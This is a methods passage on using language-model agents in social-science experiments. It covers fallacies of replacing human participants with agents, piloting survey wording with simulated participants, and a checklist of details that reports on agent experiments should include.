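Statistics can't settle what agreement between agents and people means. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, identifies six fallacies behind proposals to replace participants with models. Here they are with examples from social media research:

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Treating token prediction as human intelligence | An agent writes a sensible reply, so the researcher assumes it understood the argument as a person would |
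| Assuming that a model represents the average human | A researcher uses an agent without a persona as a typical user |
| Treating alignment as explanation | Agents and people share the same stories, so the researcher concludes that they do so for the same reasons |
| Anthropomorphism | A report says that the agents felt angry |
| Treating identity as an essence | A prompt says only "Black woman", as if this determined someone's views |
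| Substitution | A researcher uses agents as the main evidence about people |

The first fallacy matters least for prediction, because a forecast can be useful however it was produced. The third matters more to anyone testing a theory. Agents might stop sharing false headlines because their training data covered misinformation research, while people stop because they fear embarrassment. Agents' and people's sharing rates could match in one experiment but diverge when the platform hides who shared a post.

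Part of Lin's case against substitution is that researchers need human data to show that agents' answers apply to people, but collecting it removes much of the reason for using agents. This is a serious problem for replacing participants altogether. It is less serious for the mixed subjects design, which requires human data from the start and uses the agents' predictions only to make the estimate more precise.

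### Piloting the wording with agents

Agents can also help before a study begins, by revealing questions that people might misread. They don't need to answer as people would, because a question with several plausible readings needs rewriting no matter who notices them. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates 50 simulated participants, has them answer a draft survey, and collects the reasoning the model produces before each answer. Another model searches this reasoning for misunderstandings and suggests changes, which the researcher can accept or reject.

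One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past 30 days. A simulated participant familiar with AI answered "Often", reasoning that such a person would spot it, while one unfamiliar with AI answered "Not sure". The question mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they recognise.

Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with a pilot of six people and with a chat model that reviewed the survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious):

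| Source of criticism | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 2.44 |
| Chat model alone | 2.31 |
| Six people | 1.53 |

The difference between the simulation and the chat model was not statistically significant, but the simulation found 49 important errors that the chat model missed, against 11 that only the chat model found. Some of this advantage may be due to the models, since the simulation tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms and the chat review used Opus 4.6. The test also covered only one survey, which one of the researchers had written, and only two of the six people offered any criticism.

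In a separate test, 12 researchers used the tool on their own studies. They lowered its severity ratings four times as often as they raised them, but used 58% of the suggestions they reviewed. One researcher was surveying women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. The tool flagged that her survey asked women who said they had no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, a mistake her team had already found in the field.

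The same method could test the instructions and consent form for a mixed experiment, including whether readers agree on what a warning about bots means. A few human readers should still check the final version, since people may misread it in ways no agent does.

### What to report

Readers can't judge an experiment with agents, or repeat it, without the following information:

- Model versions and dates. Neubrander and colleagues name their model as "gpt-4-turbo-preview", which contains no date, whereas Cummins lists versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The report should also give the first and last day of data collection.
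- Full prompts. These include the base prompt, every persona and any text the software adds during the session. If the researchers drew several agent sets, they should explain how.
- Defaults left unchanged. Temperature, memory, feed length and reply delays all belong here, with their actual values. "Default settings" may mean something else after the next software update.
- All agent output. Other researchers need it to see what the treatment was in practice. Neubrander and colleagues withhold participants' text to protect their identities, and agents' replies need checking for the same reason, because an agent may repeat something personal that a participant wrote.
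- Exclusions of silent agents. Agents that never act, refuse to answer or return unusable text are part of the result. In Cummins's second study, one combination that still produced a score had complete answers for only 6 of 500 simulated people. Researchers should give the results with and without such agents where possible.
- Human dropout. The report should say how many people started, finished and were excluded in each condition, and how many groups lost a member. Even careful papers can be unclear on this: the group sizes that Neubrander and colleagues give in their description of the design add up to 2,267, but those in their table of results add up to 2,282.
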